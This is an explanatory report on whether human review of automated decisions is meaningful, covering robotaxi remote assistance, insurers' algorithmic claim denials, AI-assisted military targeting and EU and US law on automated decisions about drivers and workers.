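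An average also does not show surges, when many cars need help at once. During a blackout in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, traffic signals went dark and Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). City dispatchers phoned Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes.

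### Wrong advice about a school bus

All seven companies assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. An incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 suggests this protection is incomplete. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

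An empty Waymo car approached a school bus that was picking up children in Texas. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, so state law required traffic to stop. The car was the first vehicle to stop. Its software then sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally. Nobody was hurt.

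The car had behaved correctly until a person intervened. Its ability to reject advice was little use here, presumably because the software had requested help with something it couldn't determine itself. If an agent suggests a path through a cyclist, the sensors can detect the cyclist, but when the software can't tell whether a bus's signals are active, it has much less to check the agent's answer against.

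Markey's office asked whether the agent had a US licence and whether delay had contributed to the mistake. The agent was in Novi, Michigan, so moving all the jobs to the United States would not have prevented it. The NTSB hasn't yet determined why the agent made the mistake.

One wrong answer doesn't show how often agents make mistakes. Waymo measures their correctness and speed, checks samples of their work, and immediately withdraws an agent's certification after a mistake. The certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme in 2025 and found that it followed industry guidelines. But Waymo's letter doesn't include an error rate. Waymo's agents train on recordings of real events, so it should have plenty of cases with known answers that it could use to calculate one.

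### What followed in Washington and California

Markey asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, to investigate the whole industry's use of remote staff. NHTSA had already opened an inquiry in October 2025 into Waymo cars passing school buses. In December, a month before the Austin incident, Waymo announced a recall to update the software in 3,067 vehicles. The Republican congressman Buddy Carter separately asked the Transportation Department to look into Waymo's staff in the Philippines, as Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported.

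In a March press release, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) promised a bill on where remote staff are located, their qualifications, connection delays and reporting. Congress has made more progress on trucks and buses. Despite its title, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) describes a bill that had only cleared a House committee, by 62 votes to 2, in May. The bill would require remote drivers of these vehicles to work in the United States and hold the proper licence, and would count time spent monitoring a vehicle as driving time. It would also have a committee recommend how many vehicles one person may be responsible for. A broader bill covering cars had no bipartisan agreement as of June.

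A revised bill in Washington, DC, would let the city's regulator set a ratio of robotaxis to remote operators and limit the operators' hours (Rogers, 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*). A cap on cars per operator could prevent overload, but it would have to allow for how often the cars need help, which the companies won't publish.

California has gone furthest in regulating remote assistance. Rules it adopted on 28 April 2026 require remote assistants to be trained and to hold a valid driver's licence, which can be foreign. To test or run cars without a driver, a company must tell the Department of Motor Vehicles what triggers a request for help, how quickly staff respond, and the average and maximum delay. Since July, companies have also had to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds.

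The new rules still don't require companies to report how often their cars receive remote assistance. California used to require a report on each "disengagement", when a test car's self-driving mode had to shut off for safety. It now requires reports on other events instead, including "immobilizations", in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and somebody must retrieve it or drive it away. An incident doesn't count as an immobilization if a remote assistant gets the car moving again with advice alone. The Austin incident wouldn't count either, because the car moved when it should have stayed still.

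### Presto, Nate and Just Walk Out

Robotaxi companies have at least acknowledged their remote staff. Other companies have sold services as automatic while people did much of the work. In each of the following cases, the human work came to light through a number.

Presto Automation sold restaurants a voice system for taking drive-through orders and claimed that it removed the need for human order-takers. In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission found this claim misleading, because the vast majority of orders taken by Presto's own version of the system had needed human help. Presto settled the case without a fine. In late 2023 it had disclosed that remote workers in places such as the Philippines helped with more than 70% of orders. It had previously advertised that the system handled 95% of orders without human intervention. Bloomberg reported that Presto then changed the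 wording to intervention by restaurant staff, which meant the 95% figure could be accurate even if remote workers corrected most orders.

Nate was a shopping app that promised to complete purchases on any online shop with one tap. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million after telling investors that AI made the purchases and that people were needed only for unusual cases. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged Saniger with fraud. They allege that the true automation rate was effectively zero and that workers in the Philippines and elsewhere filled in the checkout forms by hand, which would make his claim false under any definition of "intervention".

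Amazon's Just Walk Out is a harder case. Shoppers take what they want and leave, and cameras and sensors work out the bill. The technology news site The Information reported that about 1,000 people in India worked on the system, and that in 2022 about 700 of every 1,000 sales needed human review, while Amazon's internal target was 50. Amazon called this inaccurate. It said the workers mainly labelled video to train the software, and checked only the small minority of visits where the software couldn't confidently determine what the shopper had bought. Amazon's distinction between labelling and checking is fair, but "a small minority" could mean 2% or 30%, so its answer doesn't settle how automatic the shops were.

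The actions against Presto and Saniger both concerned what investors had been told, rather than the drivers at the window who thought a machine was listening or the shoppers whose details a stranger typed in. This kind of enforcement also depends on a company having made a false claim. Robotaxi operators have chosen not to publish a rate, which makes it much harder to show that they have misled anyone.

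### What counts as an intervention

Suppose a fleet drives 10,000 miles and its cars send 1,000 requests for help. The software resolves 900 of them before anyone replies. Staff answer the other 100, and 20 of those answers change what the car does.

| What the company counts | Reported rate |
|---|---|
| Requests sent | One per 10 miles |
| Requests a person answered | One per 100 miles |
| Answers that changed the car's plan | One per 500 miles |

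All three rates are accurate, but the last makes the car look 50 times as independent as the first, so Waymo's complaint about raw request counts is reasonable. But Markey had asked for the number of sessions and the share in which human input changed the driving plan, and Waymo withheld both. May Mobility's objection that the companies' figures aren't comparable is a good argument for a standard definition, which regulators could write.

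The definition also has to specify whose work counts. Presto's revised claim left out everyone who didn't work at the restaurant. A robotaxi company could also leave out the field staff who collect stranded cars, or the agents who only confirm a plan the software proposed. Confirmations matter even though they don't change the plan, because a worker who approves a bad one has failed to prevent harm.

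A falling rate of requests for help doesn't always mean the software has become more capable, either. Its developer may have raised the level of doubt at which it asks. To tell which has happened, a regulator would need to see the rate alongside the mistakes made with and without human help. A simple count of interventions would not distinguish the wrong answer in Austin from any other request that an agent had dealt with.

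## Approvals given in seconds: insurance claims and military targets

The health insurer Cigna had a doctor sign every claim rejection and kept internal records of how many seconds the doctors spent on each one. Israeli intelligence officers have described spending about 20 seconds on each person they approved as a bombing target. In both settings, a qualified person had the authority to withhold approval but almost no time to find a reason to do so.

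### Cigna's PxDx

Many US states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna had a faster way to handle claims for tests and treatments that typically cost a few hundred dollars. Its PxDx list (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") pairs each procedure with the diagnoses for which Cigna will pay. Software checks a claim against the list and approves it if the codes match. According to former employees, the mismatches go to one of Cigna's doctors, who signs the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it takes "all of 10 seconds to do 50 ..."

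The internal records showed that Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each:

300,000 claims × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours

That is about two and a half hours per working day, shared among all the doctors involved. One of them rejected 121,000 claims in two months, which would take one 40-hour week at the average speed. Cigna's target for reviewing requests made before an expensive treatment was four minutes each, according to a later article by the same newsrooms, reposted by the doctors' campaign group PNHP. At that pace, the 300,000 claims would have taken 20,000 hours. Some medical directors complained that four minutes was too short to do a good job.

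The speed also made the denials profitable. Alan Muney, whose team built the system, told ProPublica that Cigna used to pay many small claims because reviewing them cost more than paying them. Former executives said an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it expected to reject 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim, which is less than an ordinary review could have cost.

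Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to explain further. It said PxDx exists to speed up payment for routine screenings and doesn't deny anyone care, because the review happens after treatment. In another reply, which the public broadcaster OPB put to one of the reporters, Cigna said that automation gives medical directors more time for complex cases and that patients who use in-network providers should pay nothing extra. PxDx probably does speed up payment when the codes match, but that doesn't help patients whose codes don't match. Cigna hasn't published how many claims fall into each group.

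A better defence would be that doctors can exercise their medical judgment once, when they write the list, because reading patients' files adds nothing if a test is useless for their diagnosis. But this works only if the diagnosis code captures everything relevant. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had persistent bone pain, and his doctor ordered a $350 vitamin D test that confirmed a deficiency. Cigna refused to pay. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency, although a deficiency is hard to document without a test. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial, so it would rarely have learned of mistakes like this one.

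Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. Their case relies partly on policies that said a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it could interpret the plans to permit PxDx, but in March 2025 the court found that this interpretation was an abuse of discretion, according to Thomson Reuters' *Challenge to Use of Automated Algorithm in Benefit Decisions Allowed to Proceed*. The ruling was preliminary and didn't settle whether Cigna had broken the law. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. In August 2026, when the two sides asked for slightly later deadlines, the trial was set for 30 November 2027 (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026). A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

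### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The dispute over UnitedHealth's nH Predict is about how much software shapes the decisions that doctors sign. The tool compares a patient with about six million others in a database and estimates how long the patient will stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses it for Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of US public insurance for older people. Patients and their families have been suing since November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of doctors to cut off care. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old whose rehabilitation UnitedHealth stopped covering after about 19 days. His family paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

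According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve coverage but not deny it, and they refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, all physicians, who decide without relying on nH Predict. The coordinators do use the tool to help decide when to review whether a stay should continue. So even on UnitedHealth's account, the tool affects how soon a patient's coverage comes up for possible denial, whether or not the doctor who decides sees its estimate.

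The staff may also have been under pressure to follow the predictions. Potter's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026) cites internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. On a 20-day stay, 1% is about five hours. If the target applied to individual patients and not just to averages, it left almost no room for clinical judgment.

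Potter, a former Cigna executive who now criticises the industry, also traces the widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" to the lawsuit, which alleges that about 90% of challenged denials were reversed but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals, with the other 99,800 never challenged. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so 90% is a poor estimate for the rest. The figure also describes coverage decisions, which UnitedHealth says its doctors made, and doesn't measure how accurately the software predicts the length of a stay.

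A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this type of care more than doubled after it began using the contractor naviHealth and the software nH Predict in 2019. Because UnitedHealth started using both at once, the increase doesn't show which one caused it.

In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The surviving claims concern UnitedHealth's own plan documents, which said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about whether it had designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions, how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool, and how the company evaluated and paid the staff involved. The order let UnitedHealth withhold the source code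 and left the central question, whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions, for later. The case was still at the evidence stage on 1 September, when the court's *Minute Entry* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts.

### Laws that require a clinician to decide

Both lawsuits depend partly on what the insurers had promised, but several states require by law that a clinician be involved. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI, algorithms and other software tools from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another competent clinician must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. The words "other software tools" may matter because Cigna says PxDx isn't an algorithm.

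Khan describes a 2026 Washington law that requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a healthcare benefit. (Khan calls it HB 5395, but 5395 is a state Senate bill number.) Texas went further in 2025 with SB 815, which Khan summarises as an outright ban on using algorithms to deny benefits.

California insurers generally have to decide ordinary requests within five business days and urgent ones within 72 hours, but the state's law sets no minimum time for a review. Washington's requirement for physician review, as Khan describes it, doesn't set a minimum either. Utah's draft definition of a meaningful review does exclude reviews by clinicians who are too rushed.

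California's SB 1120 is stricter about records, requiring reviewers to consider each patient's clinical history. A doctor who signs 50 denials in 10 seconds can't have done that, so the batch signing that ProPublica described would be hard to reconcile with the law. But California already required a competent physician to make such denials before SB 1120, and the plaintiffs in the Cigna case rely on that older rule. SB 1120 lets regulators inspect the software, but to enforce the duty to consider a patient's history, they would also need to know which documents the reviewer opened.

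SB 1120 doesn't require the reviewer to be independent of the insurer. Cigna's medical directors were employees who received monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. Maryland's law on employer group plans requires reviewers to be objective and flexible, and the state's regulator told ProPublica that a doctor who rubber-stamped the software's output would struggle to comply. This standard covers the reviewer's conduct, which a regulator may find hard to judge without records.

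State laws of this kind generally don't govern employers that fund their own health plans, and federal law largely overrides them for Medicare Advantage, where UnitedHealth uses nH Predict.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published *Lavender* in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They described Lavender as an AI system that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Early in the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Officers then approved individuals for bombing, and one described spending about 20 seconds on each target and handling dozens a day.

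The main check in those 20 seconds was whether the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their fighting ranks. According to the officers, the army had checked by hand a random sample of several hundred marked people and found that about 90% belonged to the groups. It then approved much wider use of the system, accepting that about one person in ten would be wrongly marked. If that rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked.

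Checking the target's sex could catch a woman whom the system had marked by mistake, but it would catch none of the wrongly marked men. To find them, an officer would have had to examine the intelligence linking each man to an armed group, which Abraham's sources said the army didn't require. The sample also measured only the software, and the officers gave no comparable figure for how many mistakes their approval step removed.

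The Israeli military denied the central claim, that it uses an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether a person is one. It described the system as a database that cross-references intelligence sources, and said that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that a strike is lawful. Outsiders can't easily check either account, because the officers are anonymous and the army's records are secret. The two sides disagree about what the software did, but they may disagree less about human review, since an army can require an independent examination while officers under pressure spend only 20 seconds on it.

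### Maven and the school in Minab

Maven, an American system supplied by the software company Palantir, combines intelligence such as satellite images and drone video to help military staff find and prioritise targets. Newsweek (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026.

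A rate of a thousand targets in a day, or one every 86 seconds, doesn't show how long anyone spent on each decision, because many teams can work at once and staff may have prepared some of the targets long before the war. Showing that approvals were hasty would also require knowing how many people were approving strikes and what work they had done beforehand.

One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek describes press reports that cite US officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir has said there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision but did not know what role, if any, Claude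 had played in the strike.

The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so none of these explanations is officially established. The public doesn't know what part the human played in the strike, including who approved the target, how long they looked at it, what Maven showed them, and whether any warning reached them. Amodei's statement that a human decides is general and doesn't provide these details.

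The explanations could all be partly true, but they call for different remedies. If the intelligence was out of date, a reviewer with an extra hour but the same file might still have approved the strike. If warnings were ignored, either somebody had the right information but couldn't stop the attack, or somebody who could have stopped it didn't act. If people relied too much on AI, that would suggest automation bias, which more time reduces only if the reviewer uses it to look at other evidence.

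### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, commanders and operators of autonomous weapons must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American policy on these weapons does not require a human in the loop. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, the US government explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. For example, a missile-defence system may have to fire within seconds, while planners can study a building for weeks before a strike.

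That is a sensible reason not to set one rule for all weapons. But the phrase gives an outsider almost nothing to check, because it sets no minimum time, list of evidence to examine or acceptable error rate. It also governs how the military designs weapons, so a system that allows human judgment can comply even if a hurried officer exercises very little on a particular day.

The directive is also poorly suited to software like Maven, because it governs weapon systems with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions. When a program suggests a target and a person orders a strike with an ordinary missile, the weapon may have no relevant autonomy. The law of war separately requires attackers to take feasible precautions to verify their targets, but it doesn't set a minimum time for doing so either.

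### What time per decision can show

The time a reviewer spends on a case limits how much they can check. Nobody can even open a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. Twenty seconds is long enough to check a target's sex but not to work through the intelligence about him. Very short review times are therefore strong evidence against a claim of individual review, even when the reviewers are well qualified.

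A long time spent on a file is much weaker evidence that a review took place. The file can stay open while the reviewer answers email. The reviewer may also read everything and reason badly. This seems to have happened in van Terheyden's first appeal, where a doctor cited the patient's records but gave an absurd reason for the denial. A law requiring every review to last four minutes wouldn't ensure that anyone read the file, because an insurer could comply by hiding the "deny" button for the first four minutes.

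Average review times also don't show how reviewers divide their time between simple and difficult cases. Suppose two doctors each decide 100 claims in 100 minutes. The first spends ten seconds on each of 90 simple claims and eight and a half minutes on each of the ten difficult ones. The second spends a minute on every claim, which is longer than the simple ones need and too short for the difficult ones. Both average one minute per claim, but the first is probably doing the better job.

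Batch approval makes the average even harder to interpret. If a doctor signs 50 denials after 60 seconds, the recorded average is 1.2 seconds per claim. The doctor may have looked at one claim for most of the minute and ignored the other 49, or may not have looked at any.

A quick approval can look worse than it is when staff have already worked on the case. At naviHealth, a coordinator collects documents from the nursing facility before a medical director sees the case, so a decision that takes the director a few minutes may follow hours of work. An officer who gives final approval to a military target may be reading a summary of weeks of analysis. The organisation has to show that this work was done and concerned the individual case. Muney told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed the PxDx denials, so earlier staff work can't explain the 1.2 seconds.

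A useful record would include the range of review times, the size of each batch, the documents the reviewer opened, and what other staff had already checked. Regulators could use very short review times as a reason to investigate, but they would still need cases with known answers to test the slower reviewers.

### Who could receive this information

In insurance, the patient is the obvious person to inform about how a claim was reviewed. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Cigna's medical officer said in a sworn statement that patients receive a separate letter after a PxDx denial, listing the services, the diagnosis codes and the policy Cigna applied. Those details explain the grounds for the denial but not whether a doctor opened the file. One plaintiff says he received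 a letter that mentioned PxDx but learned what Cigna was doing only from ProPublica's article. Cigna denies sending that letter.

Van Terheyden's denial letter was signed by a doctor, which could easily suggest that the doctor had considered his case. Disclosing in the letter that software had matched two codes and that no doctor had read his records would have helped him decide whether to appeal. This would be even more useful to patients who assume a doctor's decision must be right and simply pay the bill. Insurers could give regulators the full distribution of review times and the results of appeals. Cigna's scorecards show that an insurer can collect at least part of this information without much trouble.

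An army can't send a similar letter to the person it is about to bomb, and publishing its targeting methods could help an enemy avoid them. Inspectors general and legislative committees with security clearance could examine the records in private. They could check how long each approval took and what evidence the officer opened, and compare the targets with what investigators later found on the ground. Israel's sample of several hundred people, if the officers described it correctly, shows that an army can measure its software's mistakes during a war. An army could use the same method to measure the mistakes that remain after a human approves the targets.

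These inspectors serve the same state as the officers they inspect, and the public has to trust them to report serious failures. The need for secrecy also weakens with time. After a campaign, a government could publish average review times and error rates without revealing how it found any particular target. An insurer can still pay a wrongly denied claim after seven months, as Cigna did for van Terheyden, but the families in Minab have no decision left to appeal. What they learn about the approval depends largely on what the Pentagon releases.

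## Uber and Ola drivers and the legal test of meaningful human involvement

Uber closed the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud and told them its decision was final. The drivers argued in the Dutch courts that software had dismissed them, while Uber maintained that its staff had reviewed each case. The judges therefore had to decide how much a person must do before a decision no longer counts as automated. The legal term for that minimum is meaningful human involvement, which requires a reviewer with the information, competence, time and authority to change the decision.

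The campaign group Worker Info Exchange brought the case for drivers in Britain and Portugal, along with two others demanding data from Uber and from Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company (TaxiPoint, *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*). It sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters.

### Why a company gains by having a reviewer

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must have safeguards, which normally include the right to have a human step in, to give their side and to contest the result.

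Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a person really takes part in the decision, the company needs no exception and owes none of these safeguards. It may also owe less of an explanation. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal limited this right to decisions that fall under Article 22. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, criticises that reading because an algorithm can be crucial to a decision that a human formally makes. Austria's data protection authority had read the right more broadly in 2020.

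A reviewer who never changes a decision can therefore still be valuable to a company if a court accepts that the review was real.

### What Uber said its staff did

Uber's software used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud. When it flagged a driver, Uber said, a risk team in Kraków investigated manually. Internal protocols required the team to look at facts beyond the software's output, and two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account. In March 2021 the Amsterdam district court accepted Uber's explanation and dismissed the drivers' claim, according to a summary by the law firm De Clercq.

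The drivers did better in the Ola case, where the same court found that some penalties on drivers' pay were automated decisions. UK Human Rights Blog (2021) reported that their lawyer believed this was the first time a court had found that workers were subject to such decisions. In a separate case in April 2021, the court also ordered Uber to reinstate several drivers, but Uber had not defended itself, so the court didn't test any evidence about Uber's reviewers.

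Requiring two people to agree helps only if they investigate independently. Suppose each reviewer would clear a wrongly accused driver one time in ten. If both look at the case separately, there is a 19% chance that at least one of them objects. If the second reviewer copies the first, the chance stays at 10%, and if neither opens the file, it is zero.

On 4 April 2023 the Court of Appeal overturned the district court's finding for three of the four drivers. It held that Uber had not shown that its staff's work was "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation that Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of one of the barristers who advised the drivers, published. Accounts of the judgment by BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, WageIndicator's *April 2023* and the AI Incident Database mention several gaps in Uber's evidence:

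- how the reviewers had influenced the decisions
- what qualifications they had
- whether anybody had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side
- examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a blocked driver before deciding whether to close the account

The remaining driver lost. Uber had interviewed this driver before closing the account, and the court thought this made real human involvement plausible.

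The two courts heard much the same description of Uber's process. The district court accepted it, while the appeal judges wanted evidence that the process had made a difference. The appeal judges' test is better, because almost any company can write a protocol that tells its staff to think for themselves.

The test still measures influence, not accuracy. A high override rate would have been good evidence that Uber's reviewers could change the outcome, but not that they had cleared the right drivers. An interview can give the reviewer information that the software lacked, such as an innocent reason for a strange route, but the reviewer may already have made up their mind.

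### The order and the fine

The court ordered Uber to explain the decisions to the three drivers, including which factors it had considered and, in general terms, how much weight each carried. Uber had argued that these were trade secrets and that fraudsters could use them to avoid detection. The court found that this didn't justify withholding everything, though it is a reasonable argument for hiding the exact rules. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the person may see.

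According to the drivers' union ADCU, the district court found in October 2023 that Uber had failed to comply with the Amsterdam order for two drivers and owed €584,000 in penalties.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority imposed a much larger fine on Uber, €824.99 million, over decisions made between 2018 and 2022. The case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in France. The French regulator CNIL, which worked on the case, reports in its statement *Automated decisions* (2026) that Uber's systems had temporarily deactivated accounts for suspected fraud and had deactivated others temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

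Uber is appealing. It says that its current policies include human review and let drivers contest a suspension, and that it no longer permanently closes accounts by automated means alone (DutchNews.nl, 2026).

The fraud cases covered by the fine and by the 2023 judgment seem to concern different stages of the same process. Software immediately blocked a suspected driver's account, which stopped the driver from earning, and staff in Kraków later decided whether to close the account permanently. Even a careful review at that later stage would not have given a person control over the initial block, so a company that says "a person reviews every deactivation" should also say whether the review happens before or after the driver is blocked.

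### When a score is already the decision

The machine and the human can also be in separate companies, with one company calculating a score and another acting on it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this arrangement in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan because of her SCHUFA score. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied a number and that lenders made the decisions.

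The court disagreed and ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to deal with the person. The German court that had referred the case said a poor score led to refusal almost every time. Under SCHUFA's argument, the woman would have had nobody to ask about her score, because the agency would not have counted as making the decision and the bank didn't know how the score worked.

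Suppose a delivery platform buys fraud scores from an outside firm and has its own staff review every courier who scores above 90. In a year they review 1,000 couriers and close 990 accounts. Before the ruling, the firm could argue that it made no decisions, and the platform could argue that its staff made them. Now the score itself is probably an automated decision, even if a person signs off afterwards.

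The ruling is less helpful in other situations. If staff had closed 700 of the 1,000 accounts, it is unclear whether they would have drawn "strongly" on the score, because the court set no percentage. Staff who review each case carefully can also have a high rate of agreement with the software if it is usually right. A platform that wanted to lower that rate could tell staff to overturn one in ten scores at random, which would not improve the review.

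The court was also considering a score that one organisation passed to another. Its reasoning may extend to a company like Uber that builds its own software, but the gap that concerned the judges is smaller there because the company can't claim ignorance of how the score works. Software can also influence a reviewer without producing a score. A program that summarises a courier's file but leaves out the courier's explanation may affect the decision just as much.

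The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, suggests a broader approach in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). It recommends that deployers presume decisions are automated where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations. One example is a tool that police in Durham, England, used to predict reoffending. Officers had the final say on what happened to a suspect but frequently followed the tool. The paper isn't a legal interpretation, so a court need not adopt the presumption. But the presumption would at least require the deployer to justify its reliance on the system, which outsiders can rarely investigate.

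### Three definitions of human involvement

European regulators' guidelines on Article 22, last revised in 2018, say that a company can't avoid the law by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened this part. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, companies may make most solely automated decisions if they provide safeguards. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". The Act doesn't define that phrase in detail, so the data protection regulator's guidance matters a good deal, though ministers can add to the definition by regulation. The regulator's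 guidance on AI, which predates the Act, requires reviewers to play an active part and weigh the system's recommendation.

California's privacy rules define human involvement in the regulation itself. They apply to technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in important matters such as loans, housing and work, including suspending or dismissing workers. By 1 January 2027, businesses already using such technology must notify people and often let them opt out, unless a human is sufficiently involved.

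| | EU guidelines | UK Act and regulator's guidance | California's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Authority to change the decision | Authority to go against the recommendation | Authority to make or change the decision |
| Understanding | Competence to change the decision | Competence to go against the recommendation | Must know how to interpret and use the output |
| What the reviewer considers | All the relevant data | All the input data, plus other factors | The output and any other relevant information |
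| Extra factor | Routine acceptance doesn't count | How far profiling produced the decision | None |
| Minimum time or hit rate | None | None | None |

The three are close enough that a company could design one review process to satisfy them all. California's is the easiest to audit because it gives a short list of conditions. It is also narrower than an earlier draft by the state's privacy agency, which covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human's decision and would have included many of the cases that SCHUFA covers. Under the final rules, a reviewer who analyses the score and the other evidence is enough, even if the decision nearly always follows the score.

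Cigna's doctors had the authority to approve a claim and the medical training to assess it, but they could not have considered all the relevant information in 1.2 seconds, so such a review should fail all three tests. A reviewer who reads the whole file and then wrongly agrees with the software would pass them. The tests can rule out the most superficial reviews, but they can't show that the remaining reviewers catch mistakes.

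Britain's looser law may incidentally discourage fake human involvement, because a company that can lawfully automate a decision has less reason to pretend that a person made it. Some incentive to pretend remains, however, because the safeguards still cost money.

### The Platform Work Directive

The EU has stricter rules to protect the about 43 million people who find work through apps. Its 2024 Platform Work Directive covers systems that "take or support" decisions about workers, so a platform can't avoid the rules by adding a human reviewer. This closes the gap Metikoš complained about, at least for these workers.

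Platforms must tell workers which automated systems they use, what kinds of decisions these systems take or support, and the main factors involved and their relative importance. They must also disclose the grounds for suspending or closing an account. A worker can demand that a human contact explain a decision, and the platform must give written reasons for a suspension or dismissal. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply.

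Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The people who oversee the systems need the competence, training and authority to override them, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. None of the three general definitions offers that protection. The protection matters because a reviewer with formal authority may still let a bad decision stand if they fear for their job.

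Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Stawiska (2026) reported the next day that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had met the deadline (*Only four EU countries met the deadline*). Roughly ten others had finished consultations or published work plans (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*), and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met some of the requirements. Key parts of the Czech draft law should take effect on 1 January 2027 (Szabová, 2026, *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*). Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*).

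The delay matters because a worker generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until national law implements it. An Uber driver in Berlin still has to rely on Article 22, where the meaning of "solely" is disputed. The Court of Justice can fine countries that are late, as it fined Germany €34 million in 2025 over a directive on whistle-blowers.

### Whether stricter review is worth the delay

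One objection to these rules is that they slow down routine decisions without improving them. The EDPS takes this seriously and quotes a warning by Crootof and colleagues that a hybrid of human and machine can combine the faults of both, with slow humans delaying fast software and biased humans making consistent software inconsistent.

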